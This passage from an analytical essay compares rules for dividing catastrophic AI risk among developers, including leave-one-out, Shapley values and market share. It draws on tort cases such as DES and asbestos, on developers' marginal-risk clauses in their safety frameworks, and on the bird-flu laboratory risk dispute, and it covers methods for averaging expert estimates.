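In the first version of this industry, each company might cause a catastrophe independently of the others. The probability is 2% for A and 1% each for B and C. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 = 3.95\%$$

In the second version, a single 4% risk exists as long as any one of the companies continues. Perhaps a terrorist group would use whichever dangerous model it could get.

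**Leave-one-out.** This rule subtracts the risk that would remain without a company from the risk with it. If the risks are independent, A's contribution is

$$R(A,B,C) - R(B,C) = 3.95\% - 1.99\% = 1.96\%$$

and B and C contribute 0.97% each. The three figures add up to 3.90%, almost the whole risk. Callahan and Mankin's simulations of single companies' emissions used the same rule, and their figures nearly added up too. But if any one company is enough to keep the risk at 4%, removing A changes nothing, and neither does removing B or C. All three contributions are zero, although the three companies create the entire risk between them. Charging each company with the whole 4% would avoid the zeros but bring the total to 12%, three times the risk that exists.

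The rule is valuable because it measures how much safer the world would be if a company stopped, which is what someone deciding whether to stop it needs to know.

**Equal shares.** Dividing the total by the number of companies requires no information about any of them, so it is a natural default, and Chinese law uses it as one. *LEGO* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning by AI, includes a test question about two neighbours whose goats roam together and eat someone's crops. If nobody can tell how much each goat ate, the neighbours pay equally. The defect of equal shares is that company A would pay no more than company B, even though A is twice as dangerous.

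Dividing the risk by market share or compute share assigns 10% of it to a company with 10% of the customers or 10% of the computing power. Auditors can check these shares, but the shares don't measure danger, so the most reckless company could be assigned little of the risk because it is small.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule now called the **Shapley value** in 1953. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had earned it together. When the rule is applied to risk, each company's share is the amount it adds to the risk when companies enter the industry one at a time, averaged over every possible order of entry.

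Three companies can enter in six orders. If any one company is enough to create the 4% risk, whichever enters first adds 4% and the others add nothing. Each company comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is 4% × 2/6, or 1.33%. If the risks are independent, A adds 2% when it enters first, 1.98% when it enters second and 1.96% when it enters last, for an average of 1.98%. The general formula is

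$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* companies, *S* is a group that might already be present when company *i* enters, and *R* is the risk that a group creates. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the companies in *S* come before *i*.

The table adds a third version of the industry, in which the 4% risk exists only if all three companies continue, perhaps because an attacker would need to combine their models. The assumed market shares are 10% for A and 45% each for B and C.

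| Rule | Independent risks (A, B, C) | Any one is enough (A, B, C) | All three are necessary (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.96%, 0.97%, 0.97% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Equal shares | 1.32% each | 1.33% each | 1.33% each |
| Market share | 0.40%, 1.78%, 1.78% | 0.4%, 1.8%, 1.8% | 0.4%, 1.8%, 1.8% |
| Shapley value | 1.98%, 0.99%, 0.99% | 1.33% each | 1.33% each |

The Shapley value is the best of the four for dividing a bill. Its shares always add up to the total, and a company pays nothing if it adds no risk, whatever order the companies are counted in. But it is a poor guide to action, because it gives A the same 1.33% in the last two columns even though A's stopping would remove the whole risk in one case and none of it in the other. Anyone deciding which company to shut down would need the leave-one-out figures.

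The Shapley value also depends on what counts as a separate company. If any one company is enough to create the risk and B merges with C, their combined share falls from 2.67% to 2%, though they run the same models as before. If a fourth company enters instead, A's share falls from 1.33% to 1%, though A is no safer.

Finally, the rule requires an estimate of the risk from every possible combination of companies. Three companies have 8 combinations, including the one with no companies, and ten have 1,024. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) notes that the calculation can be intractable in general, although its model of how losses spread allows a shortcut. For AI, getting the estimates is harder than doing the calculation, because surveys don't yet provide even two of the 1,024, the risk with a named developer and the risk without it.

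### Whether others would build it anyway

Developers often defend their work by claiming that if they stopped, others would build the same thing. If the claim is true, a developer's leave-one-out contribution is close to zero.

The claim fails if the risks are independent. When A leaves, the total falls from 3.95% to 1.99%, even though B and C carry on. A could reply that its customers and engineers would move to B and C and make those companies more dangerous. That is plausible, but B and C would each have to double their risk, to about 2%, for A's departure to make no difference.

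So a developer has to show that any one company in its industry is enough to create the full risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that this would hold for misuse only if attackers knew about a rival's dangerous model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people who use unsafe models. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% risk carry nearly 2% together.

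The excuse is therefore most convincing for misuse by a well-informed attacker who would try other companies' models. It is least convincing for loss of control, because each company that trains its own system adds another chance of failure. Loss of control could also kill the most people, so it may account for the greatest expected harm.

If a rival would have needed another year to build the same system, the developer has also brought the danger forward by a year that governments and safety researchers could have used to prepare.

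Even if the claim is entirely true, A, B and C can all make it, and they can't all be innocent. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, imagine that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so neither child made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that nobody broke the bottle. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before that person's act became decisive. For each child, only the other's throw would have to change, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. For A, both B and C would have to stop, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

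These degrees don't always add up to one, so they are better for describing responsibility than for dividing harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Any given mine becomes decisive only if three others protect him, so each mine's degree of responsibility is 1/4 and the total is 5/4. The Shapley value would assign each mine a fifth of the harm, while leave-one-out would assign none of it to any mine.

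### Joint harm and tiny contributions

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Because Y also shoots, X's shot leaves the man no worse off, and the same is true of Y's shot. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act harms no one.

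To keep this principle from including bystanders, Parfit defines the people who together harm someone as the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If any one developer is enough to create the 4% risk, that group is A, B and C. A fourth company that makes harmless translation software doesn't belong to it.

One reply is that only the group has done wrong, because A can't reduce the risk by itself and so there is nothing A alone should have done differently. This is a reasonable point about what A can achieve, but the same argument would excuse X and Y, and few people would accept that X is innocent because Y also fired.

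Parfit also describes a case that helps the developers. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can raise them in a lift by standing on a platform. A fifth person is ready to replace any of the four, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. Parfit is right that she should leave, because then 110 people survive instead of 100. Crediting her with a quarter of the hundred lives would wrongly favor staying, because 25 is more than 10.

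The two cases are consistent. Shares are a bad guide to what someone should do next, and replaceability is a good reason to do something more useful, but it doesn't justify joining in a harm. An engineer who leaves a developer to work on pandemic defences is in the rescuer's position, even if someone else replaces her. A developer that continues because its rivals would continue anyway is closer to X.

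Another problem arises when each contribution is too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the electric current through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any single torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that considering each act's expected harm resolves such cases. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but 1 in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered. Kagan argues that some presses in the torturers' case must also make a noticeable difference, since a thousand presses that each made none could not add up to agony.

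Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that this doesn't follow, because "feels worse" is a vague term. Similarly, adding one grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, though adding enough of them does. Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 to the chicken calculation. Shops and suppliers hold spare stock and throw some of it away, so the chance that one purchase changes an order may be far below 1 in 25, and the purchase's expected effect can then be much smaller than the average effect.

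Nefsky's objection matters little for AI, since a pandemic isn't a vague matter of degree. Budolfson's matters a great deal. Suppose that any one developer is enough to create the 4% risk, and that B and C each have a 20% chance of stopping for reasons of their own. There is a 4% chance that both stop, in which case A's decision to continue creates the entire risk. A's expected contribution is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 4\% = 0.16\%$$

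or 12.8 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If B and C each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping, the figure would fall to 320 deaths. But if they would stop only together, say because of a new law or a frightening accident, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would bring it back up to 320,000. The claim that others would build it anyway therefore depends on how certain the others are to continue, and on whether the same events would stop them all.

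### Marginal risk in developers' own policies

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that explain what safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered the risk of their models relative to their competitors'. This comparison is leave-one-out reasoning with the company's rivals as the baseline.

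The strictest version is the "uniquely enable" test in Meta's framework of February 2025. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so equally dangerous rival models can all fall below the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly admit that it is doing so, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1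 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Similarly, under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company may adjust its protections against theft if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. It also describes its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them.

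Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

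The current policy also restricts how Anthropic may use the argument. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on a comparison with rivals to justify continuing, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits continuing will bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. This is good practice because readers need both figures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists reporting both overall and marginal risk as one of the ways these reports go further than Anthropic's earlier model documentation.

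Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems add relatively little, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The weak point is the word "unavoidably", because a rival can avoid posing a risk even if Anthropic can't prevent it. If A, B and C each treat the risk from the other two as unavoidable, all three can correctly report a small marginal risk and none of them has to reduce the 4%.

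Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. The company promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This follows the leave-one-out rule quite closely, since a company with no close rival can't claim that anyone would replace it.

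Williams and colleagues raise several practical objections to these clauses. A company would have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, even though it may be unsure of its own. Anthropic, for example, applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Competitive pressure would also encourage a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Twenty changes that each add 0.1 percentage points may each look acceptable alone, but together they add 2 points.

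The strongest comparison is with aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the other developer helps only a little, because the least safe company would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its own standards.

### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

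Courts have had to divide harms in similar circumstances. Their simplest solution is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the people responsible. If Suzy and Billy are both responsible for breaking a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, its owner can recover all $100 from Suzy, as Chockler and Halpern explain. Each child is liable for the full $100, but the owner can't collect more than $100 in total.

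Some versions of joint and several liability make a party liable for the whole loss only if it bears most of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI causes harm, explains one such rule to its participants using a $100,000 loss caused by a company that deployed an AI system and by the system's user. If the company is 51% at fault and only the company has money, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from it. If the company is 50% at fault, the victim can recover only $50,000. A difference of one percentage point therefore doubles what the company owes, although nobody can estimate fault to within a point.

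Joint and several liability still requires the victim to show who was involved, which the plaintiffs in the DES lawsuits could not do. American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women for decades to prevent miscarriages. Some of those women's daughters later developed cancer and sued, but about 200 companies had made the drug to much the same formula, and few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took.

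In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES while pregnant with her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used shares of the national market and refused to release a company that could prove its pills had not caused a particular woman's cancer. If a company with 10% of the market made only red pills and the claimant's mother took blue ones, the company would escape liability in California but pay 10% of the damages in New York. The court measured each company's culpability by "the amount of risk of injury each defendant created to the public-at-large".

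British judges faced a similar problem with asbestos. Workers who developed mesothelioma had often breathed the dust at several workplaces, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a worker could recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased his risk of the disease.

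The Lords limited this in *Barker v Corus* (2006), which concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for two companies and while self-employed. They held each employer liable only in proportion to the risk it had created. This caused immediate problems because many of the employers had gone out of business. If a firm responsible for half of a man's exposure no longer existed and had no insurer, his family would lose half their compensation.

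Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma less than three months later, in the Compensation Act 2006. A victim can now recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. The Act doesn't cover other diseases, and the Court of Appeal applied *Barker*'s proportional approach to lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016).

*Hymowitz* comes closest to charging a company for expected harm. It makes a company pay for endangering the public, even if the company never endangered the claimant, whereas the employer in *Barker* paid only for the risk it had imposed on the man who fell ill. If 1,000 women each win $1 million, a company with a tenth of the market pays $100 million, roughly the harm expected from a tenth of the pills.

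That result depends on two conditions that AI doesn't meet. All DES was equally dangerous, so market share was a good measure of risk. There were also many victims, so overpayments and underpayments in individual cases roughly cancelled out. Frontier models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and there might be only one catastrophe, after which a developer with a tenth of the risk would pay for a tenth of the harm whether or not it caused it. Even under *Hymowitz*, companies pay only after someone has fallen ill. *Barker* and the Act that reversed it show another problem for AI, because proportional shares are fair to companies but leave victims to bear the share of any company that can't pay.

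### How one developer speeds up the rest

All these calculations assume that a company's rivals behave the same way whether or not it exists. In a race they don't, since a new competitor may push the others to train larger models sooner and test them less.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with no rivals would be careful enough to create only a 1% risk of catastrophe. With two developers in the race, each creates an independent 1.5% risk, and with three, each creates an independent 2% risk. The total risk is 2.98% with two developers and 5.88% with three, so removing any one of the three would lower it by 2.90 percentage points. This leave-one-out contribution is larger than the 2% risk from the developer's own models because its presence also makes the other two more dangerous.

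The three contributions add up to 8.71%, nearly 50% more than the actual risk. The rule counts the same haste against both the company that provoked it and the company that gave in to it. The Shapley value avoids this double counting and assigns 1.96% to each. Both companies bear some responsibility, since A put pressure on B and B's managers chose to cut corners.

Courts are unlikely to hold anyone liable for harm from racing between AI developers. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) considers a developer that publishes details of its model and training, which helps slower companies catch up and leads the front-runners to move faster and take less care. Weil is unusually optimistic about using liability to govern AI, but he thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for what followed. This is reasonable for a court, which must trace an injury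 to a defendant, but an analyst should still include racing in an estimate of the developer's expected harm.

A newcomer can also make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) explains that he founded Anthropic on the theory that its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. Other companies could adopt its published safety methods and copy its good practices to compete for staff. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

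A new developer could lower the total risk by persuading others to be safer, but it would need a large effect on them. Suppose two developers each create a 1% risk and a third enters with a 1% risk of its own. The newcomer lowers the total only if it persuades both of the others to cut their risk by about half. If its entry also provokes them to go faster, it has to offset that added risk too.

Amodei writes that his strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account,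 a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei's stories about job candidates show that rivals notice good practices, but not how much risk those practices remove or how much the competition adds. Better evidence would come from comparing when rivals adopted Anthropic's safety methods with when they moved up their own model launches after an Anthropic release.

A slowdown by one developer would be another test of whether it speeds up its rivals. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If rivals relax their own schedules in response, that would suggest that Anthropic had been pushing them to move faster. If they don't, the claim that others would build the same systems anyway becomes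 more credible.

### Users, governments, investors and employees

Groups other than AI companies can also contribute to a risk. Suppose again that a 4% risk exists as long as any one of A, B and C continues, but that it also requires a particular terrorist group. Under the Shapley value, the terrorists' share is 3% and each developer's share is 0.33%, because the risk requires the terrorists but only one of the three developers. If A were the only developer, it and the terrorists would have 2% each.

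These shares measure causation, so they don't imply that a sole developer is as much to blame as a mass murderer. They also depend on which parties are counted. A government that could have banned the models and chose not to was also necessary for the harm. Adding it cuts each developer's share from 0.33% to 0.13%, though the developers' conduct is the same. The victims were necessary too, but nobody would hold them liable. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* deals with such parties by giving zero weight to anyone who suffers losses without causing any.

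The clearest way to calculate a figure for developers is to divide the risk among developers alone and state that the same deaths could also be counted in a figure for users or governments. No formula can determine which parties should be assigned a share of the risk, and the Delphi experts' view that governments share primary responsibility is not a numerical estimate.

Businesses that build products on a developer's model, known as deployers, deserve separate treatment when they change the risk themselves. For example, a bank that gives a model access to its payment systems and switches off the monitoring adds to the risk, while a shop that uses the same model to answer questions about opening hours adds almost nothing.

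Investors and employees act through the developer, so their shares of the risk should come out of its share. If A's figure is 1.33%, an investor who supplied a tenth of its money might accept a tenth of that, or 0.133%. Adding this to A's figure would count the same risk twice. An investor's share also depends on how they invested. Someone who buys new stock from a developer gives it money for computers and staff. Someone who buys existing stock from another investor gives the developer nothing directly, though demand for the stock may make it easier for the developer to raise money later.

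For an employee deciding whether to leave, her leave-one-out contribution, meaning the risk with her at the company minus the risk without her, is more useful than such a share. The share is the wrong figure for the same reason that Parfit's rescuer shouldn't credit himself with saving a quarter of the miners. Her contribution may be negative. If she is one of the few people who can get safeguards added before a release, her resignation would increase the risk, even if her employer is the most dangerous company in the industry.

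## Handling disagreement and deep uncertainty

Every rule for dividing a risk requires an estimate of that risk, and informed people's estimates can differ so much that the choice of estimate affects the result far more than the choice of rule. In 2014 and 2015, scientists on two sides of a debate over bird flu experiments started from the same accident records, but their estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million.

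### Expected deaths from a flu laboratory

The virologist Ron Fouchier and his colleagues at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but nearly 60% of patients with confirmed infections had died. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, and in October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work.

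Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a calculation. American records showed four infections of staff in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off worldwide spread, so the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was

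$$0.2\% \times (5\% \text{ to } 60\%) \approx 0.01\% \text{ to } 0.1\%$$

Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, which gives

$$(24\% \text{ to } 38\%) \times 7 \text{ billion} \times (1\% \text{ to } 60\%) \approx 17 \text{ million to } 1.6 \text{ billion deaths}$$

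The article originally gave a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion and a final range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, but those figures don't follow from the inputs. Two months later, in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) changed the death toll to 20 million to 1.6 billion and the final range to 2,000 to 1.6 million. Five months after the correction, Rozell still repeated the old range in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, then quoted it from him.

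Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which concluded that an infection caused by his laboratory would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by multiplying a series of reductions, which the table compares with Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
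|---|---|---|
| Counting staff instead of laboratories | 3.4 | His laboratory had 10 staff; the American average was 34 |
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he used "less than one" |
| Better containment and training | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of cases |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | The drugs prevent about 80% of cases |
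| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies of treated patients |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The first two rows concern how to read the accident records, and they account for a factor of only 14. The second row is also weaker than it looks. With no events observed in 2,044 laboratory-years, the statistical upper limit on the rate is about 3/2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

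Most of the gap comes from the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, which together divide the risk by 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that there was no exact figure for the effect of individual safety measures, and said he was assuming a factor of at least 10. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called this factor arbitrary. They thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if the laboratory noticed the infection quickly.

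The multiplication is also a problem, because one failure can disable several precautions at once. Nobody quarantines or treats a worker whose infection goes unnoticed. Rozell cites a study that put the chance of an undetected escape at 5% to 15%. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine and drugs can reduce the risk of spread at most tenfold, however well they work in the other nine. Precautions at Erasmus MC also can't help if the accident happens somewhere else. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, believing it was harmless.

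Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger argument, though they accepted that a laboratory's extra precautions deserved some credit, and nobody could say how much. Each side wanted the other to prove its figure. Klotz (2015) compared Fouchier's rate of one staff infection per million laboratory-years with the two per thousand that American records implied. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, answered that Klotz had not scientifically justified how to adjust the numbers for the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory.

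### How the dispute ended

The US government hired Gryphon Scientific to make an independent assessment. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described it as comparative, meaning that it measured how much riskier the altered viruses were than natural ones. The government had wanted more, but according to Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, so much data was missing that the firm had to give a relative measure instead of an absolute one. Nobody could tell the assessors how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Human error dominated the risk, but they found only one source that had measured it in biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

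Other researchers still took an absolute figure from the assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it as implying a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in the United States causes a pandemic. People now give that range more authority than the assessors were willing to give it.

The funding pause ended in 2017, when the government began reviewing projects one at a time. In July 2026 it replaced its rules with a ban. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the government can no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which the policy defines by kinds of outcome, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers work like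 Fouchier's.

So the government settled the matter without agreement on the number of expected deaths. A ban by category avoids the need for that estimate, but it can stop the wrong research. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter rules for years, said the policy could prove either too lenient or too strict.

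The dispute over flu research is a warning for anyone estimating the risk from AI. Flu researchers had accident records, infection rates from real pandemics and decades of work on vaccines, yet their risk estimates still differed by a factor of 40 million. An AI developer can produce a figure as small as Fouchier's in the same way, by multiplying together the claimed effects of its own safeguards.

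### Combining several estimates

An analyst who can't settle a disagreement may try to average the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the probability that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. These figures are invented, but the estimates in published surveys of AI researchers vary at least as much. There are three common ways to combine the five estimates, and the last column assumes that extinction would kill 8 billion people.

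| Method | Calculation | Result | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle estimate | 1% | 80 million |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together | 1.4% | 110 million |
| Arithmetic mean | Sum of the estimates divided by five | 5.3% | 426 million |

The arithmetic mean is correct if the analyst thinks one of the experts has the right model of the world and each is equally likely to be the one. The overall chance of extinction is then a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 0.5%, and so on. Since expected harm is an average over possibilities, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice for calculating it. But the most worried expert's answer accounts for three-quarters of the mean. If she changed it from 20% to 40%, the mean would rise from 5.3% to 9.3%, while the median wouldn't change.

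The geometric mean suits a different situation, where all five experts are estimating the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Forecasters often apply it to odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference here. Its weakness is that very low estimates can pull it down sharply. If the least worried expert said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.4% to 0.09%, and an estimate of zero would make it zero. The arithmetic mean would stay at 5.3% in both cases.

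The median is a poor basis for estimating expected harm, although it is the best summary of what a group thinks because nobody can move it much by exaggerating. If three experts out of five put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other two put it at 50%, the median is 0.1%, which ignores the other two experts' estimates.

The virus estimates show how badly averaging can work. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest probability was about 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, and Fouchier's highest was about 1 in 33 billion. Their arithmetic mean is 1 in 2,000 and their geometric mean is about 1 in 6 million. With the arithmetic mean, Fouchier could never do more than halve his critics' figure, even if all his arguments were sound, while with the geometric mean he could reduce the result as far as he liked by assuming more factors of 100. Neither average replaces checking whether the factors of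 100 are right.

The same choice between arithmetic and geometric means arises when the inputs are historical frequencies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff based starting points for a forecast on how often past events resembling the arrival of superhuman AI had led to catastrophe. One such event was the arrival of a much more capable species, such as humans reaching a new continent. His estimates of the share of other species that die out as a result went as high as 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69%, about thirteen times the weighted geometric mean of 0.524% from the same data. His estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction were closer together, with an arithmetic mean of 3.94% and a geometric mean of 2.78%.

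How estimates are averaged matters most when people disagree most. An analyst should choose the averaging method before seeing the estimates, and publish the individual estimates so that readers can apply a different method.

Each expert's probability of catastrophe should also be multiplied by that expert's estimated death toll before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, and another sees a 0.1% chance of one that kills 8 million. Their expected deaths are 800 million and 8,000, which average about 400 million. Averaging the probabilities and death tolls separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives about 202 million. This result is about half as large because it leaves out the fact that the expert who thinks a catastrophe is more likely also thinks it would kill more people.

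### Deciding without a single probability

Some philosophers and economists think that averaging implies knowledge that nobody has. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the underlying intuition in 1961 with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one in three, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two in three. Insurers do something similar when they add a loading to a premium for uncertainty.

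An imprecise probability is a range, such as 0.1% to 20%, covering all the probabilities a reasonable person might hold given the evidence. It is hard to know how to act on such a range. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The pandemic would kill 10 million people, and estimates of the probability that the release causes it range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Waiting a year would remove the risk, but 2,000 people would die because of delayed medical research. Releasing the model with safeguards would remove 99% of the risk, but 300 people would die because the safeguards block some useful research.

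| Option | Expected deaths at the lowest probability | Expected deaths at the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 100,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 301 | 1,300 |
| Wait a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A regulator who judges each option by its worst expected result would choose the safeguards. So would one who wants to minimise maximum regret, which is the largest number of lives by which an option could fall short of the best one. That number is 201 with the safeguards, 1,900 with waiting and 98,700 with releasing now. A more permissive rule eliminates an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. This rule eliminates waiting, but the regulator would still have to choose between the safeguards and releasing now.

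The worst-case rule is seriously flawed because whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. Someone can always give a higher figure, and at a high enough figure the rule forbids almost anything. It works only if the regulator has a defensible procedure for deciding which estimates to include in the range. The permissive rule has the opposite flaw, because with a wide enough range it rules out almost nothing and gives the regulator no guidance.

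Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, starts from the options instead of the probabilities. The analyst tests each plan under many combinations of assumptions and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Here, releasing now is better than the safeguards only if the risk is below about 1 in 33,000. At the highest probability, the safeguards are better than waiting only if they remove more than 98.3% of the risk. If they removed only 80%, the expected deaths would be 20,300.

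This is the most useful of these methods for AI because it replaces an unanswerable question with one that testers might be able to answer. No experiment can establish whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, but testers can try to get round the safeguards and report how often they succeed. The regulator still has to make the decision. If testers found that the safeguards stopped 95% of attempts, the regulator would again need to judge whether the risk was near the top of the range.

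### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

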